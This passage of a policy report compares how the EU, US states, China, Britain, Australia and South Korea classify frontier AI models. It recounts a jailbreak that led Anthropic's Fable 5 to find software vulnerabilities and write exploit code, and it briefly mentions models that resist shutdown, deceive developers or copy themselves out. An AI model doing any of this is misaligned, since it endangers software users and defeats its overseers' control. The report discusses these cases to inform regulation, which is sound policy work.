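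Several critics think the programme is voluntary only on paper. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* points out that ten days after the order, the government used export controls against two Anthropic models, which showed other developers what might happen if they displeased the government. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, although the two organisations are on opposite sides of American politics.

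These critics are probably right about the effect on the largest developers. A company that has seen the government restrict a competitor's product has good reason to cooperate, whatever the order says. But their evidence comes from how officials behaved in one summer, and a different administration could make the same programme truly voluntary, or abolish it. President Biden's 2023 order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Trump revoked it on returning to office.

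### Registration before launch in China

China's main rules for generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services that produce text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file the details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators have read this condition broadly, so most public chatbots have to register.

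The security assessment focuses on what the service writes. Under technical requirements from 2024, the company must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of harmless ones. The 31 listed risks include discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, but the first group listed is content that violates "core socialist values".

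The company sends its assessment to the provincial office of the CAC, which passes it to the national office. By the end of 2024 the CAC had registered 302 services. A company that builds an app on a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure. The CAC and six other government bodies wrote the Measures and can revise them without a vote in the legislature.

China doesn't consider training compute when deciding which models must be registered. A company has to register a small chatbot that it offers to the public, but not a far more powerful model that it uses only for its own research. California, by contrast, exempts small models but requires reports on the internal use of large ones. China's system is more like approving a medicine for sale than scheduling a drug, because officials assess a particular company's product rather than a whole category.

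### The United Kingdom and Australia

Britain tests frontier models but does not classify them. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, examines what new models can do and how easily someone can get past their safeguards. Some of these evaluations measure "human uplift", or how much more a person can do with the model than without it. Schwab and colleagues found only one other document in their sample that called for such tests, the European Code of Practice.

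The companies choose which models to submit to the Institute. The Institute has no statutory powers, so it cannot delay a release or order a developer to change a model after a bad result. In July 2024 the government said it would seek to put legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but two years later Schwab and colleagues found no such binding duty in British law.

Australia also relies on existing laws, an approach the government confirmed in its National AI Plan of December 2025. It does have a binding online safety standard from 2024 that defines generative AI and deals with material such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. The standard's duties fall on the provider of the internet service, who may not be the model's developer.

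The 2026 New South Wales framework for assessing AI contains some of the most specific questions about dangerous AI behaviour in Australian policy. They cover whether people can shut a system down without it resisting, and whether it deceives them or tries to preserve itself. State agencies must use the framework when they adopt AI. Private developers don't have to, though it may affect them indirectly if they want to sell to the state.

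In Britain and Australia, a developer that trained a model with 10^27 operations would have no more duties than one that used 10^22, as long as people used the two models for the same things. Either country's parliament would have to create a frontier category before anyone could argue about where its boundary should be.

### Twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China

Schwab and colleagues studied how governments without a leading AI company deal with general-purpose AI. They chose the European Union and nineteen others: the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Switzerland in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and India in Asia; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; Canada, Brazil, Chile and Peru in the Americas; and Australia. They used California's cut-off of 10^26 operations to decide who had a leading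 AI company. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada both train general-purpose models, but published estimates put those models below the cut-off.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the team read laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills in each jurisdiction. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if its rules responded to dangers specific to such models. AI that escapes human control and AI that helps someone obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons always qualified as such dangers. The team left out defence, court judgments and companies' voluntary promises. When a full search found nothing on a subject, the team recorded that as a result.

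Of the 101 documents found, 20 were binding law. Only five of those 20 defined the AI they covered, compared with 37 of the other 81. The five are the EU AI Act, the Korean Act and its decree, the Australian online safety standard, and a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts. Binding law contained 22% of the provisions across all 101 documents.

Sixteen of the jurisdictions addressed at least three of the study's four subjects (risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and serious incident reporting). South Africa addressed none of them after its government withdrew a draft policy in April 2026.

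Seventeen jurisdictions had at least one definition. In fifteen of them, a model is covered if it matches a written description or produces a certain kind of content. Only the EU and South Korea also use a capability threshold or let officials designate a model. They are the only two in this sample whose cut-offs could conflict, and their cut-offs differ by a factor of ten. Most of the other governments have no cut-off, which is a more basic difference.

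Many of the provisions have little legal force. For example, the team counted 136 provisions on testing in sixteen jurisdictions, but only six were binding. Ninety of the 136 let companies or agencies check their own AI. Eleven jurisdictions had a public body that evaluated AI, but only the EU's could act on what it found.

The team also looked for prohibitions that might be a starting point for an international agreement, and found 127. Few concerned weapons or loss of control. Of 39 absolute bans, 27 had no method for detecting a violation.

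The percentages do not describe the whole world, because the team chose the jurisdictions partly for the languages it could read. The team also based its definitions partly on the EU AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete than it might under another scheme. The paper is a draft and is inconsistent about South Korea. Its summary states that no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding duty on model developers to test their models, but a later chapter counts an article of Korean law as such a duty. That article tells companies to try to get high-impact AI certified in advance, which might explain the inconsistency.

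The study covers the texts, not how companies respond to them. A Japanese expert told the team that companies in Japan understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". If so, developers in at least one large market are less free than the low share of binding law suggests.

### Compute, capability or company size

Lawmakers who want a frontier category disagree about how to define it. The main proposed criteria are the compute used to train a model, what the model can do, and the size of the company that made it.

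The best argument for a compute threshold is that it gives developers early warning. A developer that plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations can tell months in advance that it will need a safety framework in California, and can hire people to write it. *Legal Considerations* adds that compute is hard to manipulate and tracks performance better than parameter count or the amount of data. The threshold can also be a single published number, so nothing about it has to be kept secret.

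In SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, California's legislators tried two ways to keep a fixed compute threshold from going out of date. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. It would have covered more and more models as training became more efficient. The final version initially covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have exempted some large models as training became cheaper.

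A single cut-off may also be wrong for specialised models. Biden's order set a cut-off of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, a thousandth of its general cut-off. His officials evidently thought that even a fairly small model could be dangerous if trained on certain subjects.

Supporters of capability tests want to measure danger directly. If legislators fear AI that can break into a power station, they can test whether a model can break into a simulated one. Rules based on such a test would cover a small model that is good at hacking and exempt a large one that isn't. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues for this reason that a government benchmark is a sounder basis for reviewing models than the one in Biden's order, although it faults the White House for making the reviews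 voluntary.

Capability tests come late and are hard to build, and they also raise a problem of secrecy. Officials have good reason to hide the questions, because a developer that knew them could train its model to fail. But if the passing score is secret too, developers can't predict which rules will apply to them. In the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), the center's innovation policy director, Kristian Stout, warned that such a system could favour established companies.

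Governments also choose whether to compare a model with a fixed standard or with its competitors. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, so a model could in principle leave the category when better ones appear, without becoming any less dangerous. A fixed standard would keep that model in the category, but the category would eventually include most new models and no longer distinguish the most advanced ones. The better choice depends on whether a government wants to watch for unknown dangers, which are most likely in the newest models, or to control a known one.

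Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate companies rather than individual models, and suggest that spending on AI research and development could trigger the rules. Many of the risks depend on how a company behaves as a whole, including how well it secures its computers and what it does with unreleased models. A company's size also changes more slowly than its list of models, and regulators can check it against audited accounts. Small firms would avoid paperwork they can't afford.

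Revenue, which the three American states use, is a weaker measure than research spending. A new company might raise billions from investors and train one of the world's best models after a year with almost no sales. It would not face the heavier duties until the calendar year after its revenue passed $500 million.

The choice of criterion matters even when governments worry about the same dangers. Consider three invented models:

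- Model A took 3 × 10^25 operations, comes from a company with $20 billion in revenue, and is an excellent hacker.
- Model B took 2 × 10^26 operations, comes from a start-up with $50 million in revenue, and is a poor hacker.
- Model C took 2 × 10^26 operations, comes from the same company as Model A, and is also a poor hacker.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
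| California's basic duties for frontier models | No | Yes | Yes |
| California's heavier duties | No | No | Yes |
| White House cyber test | Probably | Probably not | Probably not |

A security agency would worry most about Model A, but it is the only model outside California's frontier category. If its training had been more efficient and had taken 9 × 10^24 operations, it would have been below the EU's cut-off too. The Commission could still have designated it based on its test results, an option California doesn't have. This is a good argument for the EU's approach, in which developers can tell early from compute whether the rules will apply, and officials can add a model that proves more capable than its compute suggested. The approach works only if officials have the staff to find such models.

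## One AI model under several countries' rules

A company that offers one AI model worldwide has to check it against each country's rules separately. Three more invented models show how the results can differ:

- Model D took 4 × 10^25 operations to train, and its developer earns $2 billion a year.
- Model E took 3 × 10^26 operations, and its developer earns $300 million a year.
- Model F also took 3 × 10^26 operations, and its developer earns $2 billion a year.

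Suppose each company makes only one model, offers it in all five places in the table, and had the same revenue last year.

| | Model D | Model E | Model F | Difference from the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Systemic-risk model: notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, prevent theft | Same as Model D | Same as Model D | |
| California | Not a frontier model, so no duties under SB 53 | Frontier model: publish a report at release, report critical incidents | Frontier model from a large developer: as for Model E, plus a binding safety framework and quarterly risk summaries | Cut-off for D; label and duties for E and F |
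| South Korea | Below the compute cut-off, so no safety duties based on compute | If it meets the minister's other criteria: assess and reduce risks, prepare for accidents, report to the ministry | Same as Model E | Cut-off for D; label and duties for E and F |
| United Kingdom | No frontier category; the developer may volunteer for government testing | Same as Model D | Same as Model D | Duties |
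| Australia | No frontier category; existing laws apply | Same as Model D | Same as Model D | Duties |

Model D shows the effect of the thresholds most clearly. Its training used four times as much compute as the EU threshold, but would have needed two and a half times as much compute as it used to reach the threshold in California and South Korea. Its developer has a full set of safety duties in the EU and none of them in the other four places.

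In practice the gap may be narrower, because the EU defines systemic-risk models by comparison with the most advanced ones. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than twelve times as many as Model D. Model D's developer would have a reasonable case for an exemption, especially if the model also did poorly on tests.

Models E and F differ only in their developers' revenue, which matters only in California. The start-up behind Model E doesn't have to write a safety framework there, but in Europe it has the same duties as a company with nearly seven times its revenue.

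Model F is in the strictest category in all three places that have one, provided it meets the Korean minister's criteria, but the duties differ. If someone stole a copy of Model F's parameters and nobody was hurt, the developer would have five days to report the theft under the European Code of Practice. According to Kodama and Chen, California's law treats unauthorised access to the parameters as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the developer might not have to report the theft there.

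After the first report of an incident, the European Code also requires the developer to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The developer must keep its records for five years. It must also protect the model at least against insiders and against outside attackers who don't work for a government. The Code counts a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's computers as an insider. California lets the developer choose its security measures in its own framework.

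California's list of dangers overlaps with the Code's, but it leaves out harmful manipulation and adds AI that commits murder, assault, extortion or theft on its own. A developer that wrote a risk assessment only for California would have to extend it for Europe.

### How many models are between the cut-offs

Many real models have been in Model D's position. Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, includes 33 models that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train. It gives a figure for 25 of them, and 23 of those are below 10^26, which puts them above the EU's cut-off but below the one in California and South Korea. The 23 include OpenAI's GPT-4o, at about 3.8 × 10^25, and Mistral Large 2, a French model, at about 2.1 × 10^25.

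Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), have figures above 10^26. The Opus 4 figure is speculative. Epoch AI thinks the true number is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so the model could be on either side of California's threshold. The eight models without a figure include OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Many developers publish too little for anyone to calculate a model's training compute directly, so Epoch AI often estimates it from test scores. It fits a curve to the scores of models whose compute it knows and uses the curve to estimate the compute of others. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put Mistral Large 2 just below the EU's cut-off of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI also names 22 models that it believes are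 below the cut-off, though it can't rule out that they exceed it.

The list is too old to describe the models on sale today. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months, so the strongest models don't stay between the two cut-offs for long. Maldonado notes that in February 2025 Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10^26, and cites an Epoch AI projection of over 200 such models by 2030.

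In 2024, a tenfold difference between the cut-offs would have affected nearly all of the world's strongest models. By late 2026, the strongest are very probably above both, although few developers publish the figures. The EU and the other two governments now disagree mainly about older models and those that companies have kept small to save money. But Britain and Australia still disagree with the EU about the strongest models, because they have no special duties for any of them.

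### The American order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government cut off worldwide access to a frontier model without using any of the rules in the table. Anthropic had released two versions of the model on 9 June. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, to defend software against attack.

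Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including people in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its less powerful models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

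Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported a senior official's view that Anthropic's response to the concerns had led to the controls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He acknowledged that other departments had not reviewed it and said the law didn't require them to.

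Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak revealed nothing unusual. It tested several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the same demonstration code. If Anthropic was right, the government had restricted one model for a capability that several unrestricted models shared. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, raised this point in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asking whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard.

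Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, and its test doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Fable was built on a model that Anthropic described as better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. A jailbreak that exposes something harmless today may still be a sign that a more serious one is possible, and a jailbreak of the weaker models could expose much less. Officials who believed this could have published a test for it, but nobody outside the government knew what result would have satisfied the Commerce Department.

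### Whether using a model is an export

The letter relied on two legal powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence for items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

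The second power fits the order badly, because the order applied to Canadians and Britons as much as to Russians. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person.

A deeper objection is that Fable's users never receive the model. They send it questions over the internet and get text back, while the parameters stay on computers that Anthropic or its cloud providers control. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau treated remote use of software as outside its rules. Congress has been considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau doesn't already have it.

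Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's possible argument that access to a model eventually gives away the technology. Foreign companies can send a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train their own, a process called distillation. Export law already covers a similar case. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The same reasoning should apply to distillation, which is also laborious and produces an imperfect copy.

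The critics have the better argument on these texts. On 23 June, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government lifted the controls a week later. Mayer Brown warns that the government's interpretation, if it stands, could extend well beyond Anthropic to other companies that sell AI or security software over the internet.

### The effect outside the United States

Users in other countries lost Fable even though their governments had not restricted it. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost access (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with countries such as Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, described Europe's dependence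 on American technology as something "we have always known, but never really felt".

When Australia imported morphine solution from Britain in 2023, Australia's rules applied to each bottle once it arrived in Sydney, and the British government had no way to take it back. People in Sydney who used Fable, by contrast, were using computers that an American company controlled, and a letter from the US government was enough to end their access the same day. For a model that people use remotely, the classification in the developer's home country may therefore matter most.

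An open model is more like a bottle of morphine, because a government can't switch off copies that people have already downloaded. The Economist noted that China's best models were mostly open and only months behind America's. It advised other countries to make it easy for their businesses to switch to non-American models.

### How the restriction ended

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

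The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks requests and answers that look dangerous. The company said the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards.

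Officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which assesses AI risks for the Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide shutdown, unless the officials reached this view only after the order.

The government placed a milder restriction on OpenAI that month, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Within weeks, it had used a binding order for one leading American developer and a request for another. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process.

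### Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 and the unit of classification

Anthropic released new versions of both products in November. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

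A law could classify the underlying model, which would put Fable and Mythos in the same tier. It could instead classify each product as the customer receives it and treat Mythos more strictly.

The EU classifies the shared model partly by whether it took more than 10^25 operations to train. The safeguards Anthropic added later don't change that figure, so both products would be in the systemic-risk category. Safeguards still matter because they are one way for a developer to meet its duty to reduce risks. Kodama and Chen note that, under the Code, evaluators may need to examine a version of a model with minimal safeguards. That would mean testing something closer to Mythos even if Anthropic offered only Fable in Europe.

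California also counts training compute, so it would probably treat the two products as one frontier model. South Korea's law refers to AI systems, which might mean each product separately, but the compute used to train the shared model would count towards both. Britain and Australia have no frontier category, so the distinction doesn't affect the developer's duties there.

In China, a company with a similar pair of products would have to register the one with strong safeguards, because the public could use it. It might not have to register the other, more dangerous product if only vetted organisations could use it.

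The American letter of 12 June restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the same way, as one would expect if officials were classifying the model they share. From 26 to 30 June, however, approved organisations could use Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, while Fable remained under the full restrictions. Classifying by model or by product would not explain this difference. Officials seem to have been classifying the users, and to have trusted a power company with Mythos more than the general public with Fable.

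The White House's secret tests for "covered frontier models" could classify either the model or the product. If officials test the model without its safeguards, Fable and Mythos will get the same score. If they test each product as sold, Fable may do badly enough at hacking to stay outside the category. Testing products would give developers a strong reason to invest in safeguards, but the classification would be wrong as soon as someone found a serious jailbreak.

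British drug law puts weak morphine solution in a less restricted tier only if nobody can readily extract the morphine. The equivalent test for Fable would be how easily someone could bypass its safeguards and gain access to Mythos's capabilities. But AI developers have no agreed way to measure the strength of a safeguard.

Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can find it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping develop the proposal. The technique in Amazon's report would presumably score low on the first point, because weaker models could do the same. Even with agreed scores, a government would still have to decide how bad a jailbreak must be before Fable moves into the same tier as Mythos.

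Some duties have to apply to the underlying model, however countries classify Fable and Mythos. Someone who stole the model's parameters could run it without the classifiers Anthropic uses on Fable, so weaker security for Fable, the safer product, would put both at risk. Rules about who may use each product can reasonably differ. For now, Anthropic sets most of those rules itself by deciding which organisations qualify for Mythos.

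## What has and has not brought AI rules closer together

A company that sells one AI model in several places has less work to do if those places define a frontier model the same way. In March 2026, New York replaced most of its definition with California's. Companies can also reuse some of the work they do for one law to comply with another, and Congress is considering federal rules that would replace the state ones. International bodies have had much less effect on which models laws cover.

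### New York copies California

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators would rewrite parts of it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's SB 53. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, negotiated a compromise that used much of the Californian text but kept some of his own provisions. Hochul's official reason for seeking changes, quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine, was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, also mentions pressure from the technology industry.

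Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* describes how the two states' texts differed in 2025. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists what New York then changed.

| | New York's original law | California's law | New York's amended law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations | As in California |
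| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of a frontier model that have spent over $100 million in total on training compute | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | As in California |
| Harm the law aims to prevent | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | As in California |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | As in California |
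| Special protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both states set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations from the start. New York dropped its extra conditions on cost and its rule on distilled models, which are trained on a larger model's answers. CSIS suggests that legislators added the distillation rule because of DeepSeek-R1, a cheap but capable Chinese model released in January 2025.

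These changes affect which duties a company has. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in revenue spent $150 million on compute to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. New York's original law would have imposed every duty on it, but the amended law imposes only the basic ones, as California's does.

Copying California's law weakened New York's in several ways. New York's law lost its ban on dangerous releases, and its fines fell by 90%. But it gained some duties from California's, including reports on new models at release and quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use.

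The two laws still differ. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts at least every two years, and to pay a fee towards the regulator's costs. The regulator can write further rules, so the two laws could diverge again. A bill on the New York State Senate's website would reduce that risk by having the regulator consider other states' laws and international standards when drafting rules.

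Illinois adopted California's definition of a frontier model, as Maldonado notes, and added a yearly audit. A bill in Massachusetts also follows California. Michigan's bill still bases coverage on spending. It applies to developers that have spent over $5 million on compute for a model and over $100 million for all their models in the past year. CSIS expects Michigan's bill to move towards the text of California's SB 53 too, and thinks that law has had a "lock-in effect" on other states.

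The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's 2023 order, which predates all of these laws and has since been revoked. Maldonado argues that the figure has no strong technical basis, and no model on the market had reached it when Biden's officials chose it. States copied it without having to show that it was a good one.

### Using the same work for several laws

California and New York have both prepared for a future federal rule. California's SB 53, as published on the legal database Counsel Stack, lets the state's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's own incident reporting. The federal document must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and its reporting standards must be at least substantially equivalent to California's.

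A developer can use this alternative by telling the office that it intends to. It then meets California's reporting duty by meeting the federal standard, and violates California law if it violates that standard. The office must withdraw the designation if the federal standard no longer qualifies. Because guidance documents are eligible, California could fine a company for ignoring federal advice that no federal agency enforces, if the company had chosen to rely on it.

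New York's version is much the same, but the developer must send the state a copy of each federal report. Neither clause covers the other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, and neither lets a developer comply by meeting foreign standards. A developer that has reported an incident to the European Commission still has to report it to California if the incident meets California's definition. Congress has not passed an incident-reporting law for frontier models, so developers have had little chance to use the clauses.

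The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a common way to comply with the AI Act across 27 countries. It also affects companies that don't sign it. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which these companies are expected to explain how their own measures meet the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the Code. The Commission may also ask them for more information and more access to their models. Meta declined to sign, so it may have to compare its own measures with the Code.

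The Code has no legal force in California, but a company can use the same evidence under the Code and California's rules, such as a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. California also lets developers put their release reports inside a longer document, such as the model card that many already publish. *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, concluded that companies under both regimes would still have to plan for the differences.

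European rules might spread without other governments copying them. In what lawyers call the Brussels effect, companies follow EU rules worldwide because one product is cheaper to make than two. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this will happen with AI. Christoph argued in 2026 that AI developers can easily separate markets. When the EU passed its data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that store personal data and had no reason to keep weaker ones for everyone else, but an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to European customers. Iradukunda argued in 2025 that the Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customising models for each market would cost so much that signatories would follow the Code worldwide.

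Each argument seems right about some duties. A developer that protects its model's parameters from theft to satisfy the EU also protects the model that Americans use. Incident reports don't have this effect, because officials in Sacramento won't see a report sent to Brussels unless someone forwards it. Safeguards such as classifiers may or may not benefit users elsewhere, since a company can switch them off for users in one country.

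### Proposals for a single American rule

Congress can override state laws, a power called pre-emption. Its first serious attempt to do so for AI would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years and put little in their place. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with "onerous" ones. The laws in California, New York and Illinois took effect or passed anyway.

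Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a narrower proposal in June 2026. Their draft Great American AI Act would have blocked for three years any state law that specifically regulates the development of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

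The draft took most of its rules from the states. It used the same cut-off of 10^26 operations and required similar safety frameworks and release reports. It also required large developers to hire a licensed auditor within a year and every six months after that, which is more often than Illinois requires.

The federal draft would still have changed the duties in each state. Developers in New York would have had 15 days to report most incidents instead of 72 hours. The federal definition of an incident was broader than California's because it did not require anyone to be hurt, but it left out cases where a model deceives its developer to avoid controls. Developers with less than $50 million in revenue would have had no frontier duties, though the state laws give them some.

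Industry groups, civil society organisations and trade unions all opposed the draft bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The legal research group LawAI wrote that Congress should not pass it as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower pre-emption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

Obernolte and Trahan revised the draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. Capitol Releases reports that they narrowed the pre-emption after seven weeks of comments, and that the advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, endorsed the bill. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) notes that the bill keeps the 10^26 cut-off but lets officials change the number by rule, which California's officials can't do.

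However, the bill sorts companies differently than the states do. A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) puts a frontier developer in the large tier if it has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. The figures for the very large tier are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill text published by her office counts training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation as development spending.

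Consider two invented companies that have each trained a model above 10^26 operations:

- Company G has $300 million in revenue and has spent $1.5 billion on AI development.
- Company H has $2 billion in revenue and has spent $400 million on AI development.

Company G would be large only under the federal bill, and Company H only in California. A single federal rule would therefore change which companies have the heavier duties, as well as remove duplicate paperwork.

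The Senate has been considering stricter rules. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Under that draft, a developer might need to worry more about whether it could release its model at all than about filling in forms in several states.

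None of these proposals had become law by early December. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats won both chambers in November. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to survive the change in control, but thinks the change could lead to a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties to Europe.

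### Technical standards

A technical standard is a published method that many organisations agree to follow, such as a procedure for testing whether a model resists jailbreaks. Legislators can refer to a standard instead of writing the procedure into each law. If two governments refer to the same standard, a company can run the test once for both.

Laws in the EU and some US states leave room for AI standards. The EU still lacks the formal standard that would give developers of general-purpose models a presumption of compliance. California requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. New York copied its framework requirements from California.

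California's rule is weaker than the European one because it doesn't name any standard or require companies to adopt one. A developer could comply by explaining its approach, even if that approach differed from its competitors'.

A testing standard would make duties more alike without changing which models they apply to. Two governments could use the same test for hacking ability, but one could apply it from 10^25 operations and the other from 10^26. Maldonado proposes that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition of frontier models based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition could replace the compute cut-off, but other countries would benefit only if they adopted it too, and they may not want an American agency to decide which models their own laws cover.

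### International agreements and bodies

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies (20, by CSIS's count) voluntarily agreed to assess the risks of their most advanced models. They also agreed to set in advance the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own limit, so one company could release a model while another withholds an equally dangerous one.

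In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because the model could find security flaws. CSIS considers that decision consistent with the Seoul promises, though they gave no government the power to force it. An outside project that grades the signatories gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

Government AI institutes also work together through what is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Ten members, including Australia, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United States, launched it in November 2024. In joint tests, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their methods. The first test used Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, and later ones covered other languages and AI agents.

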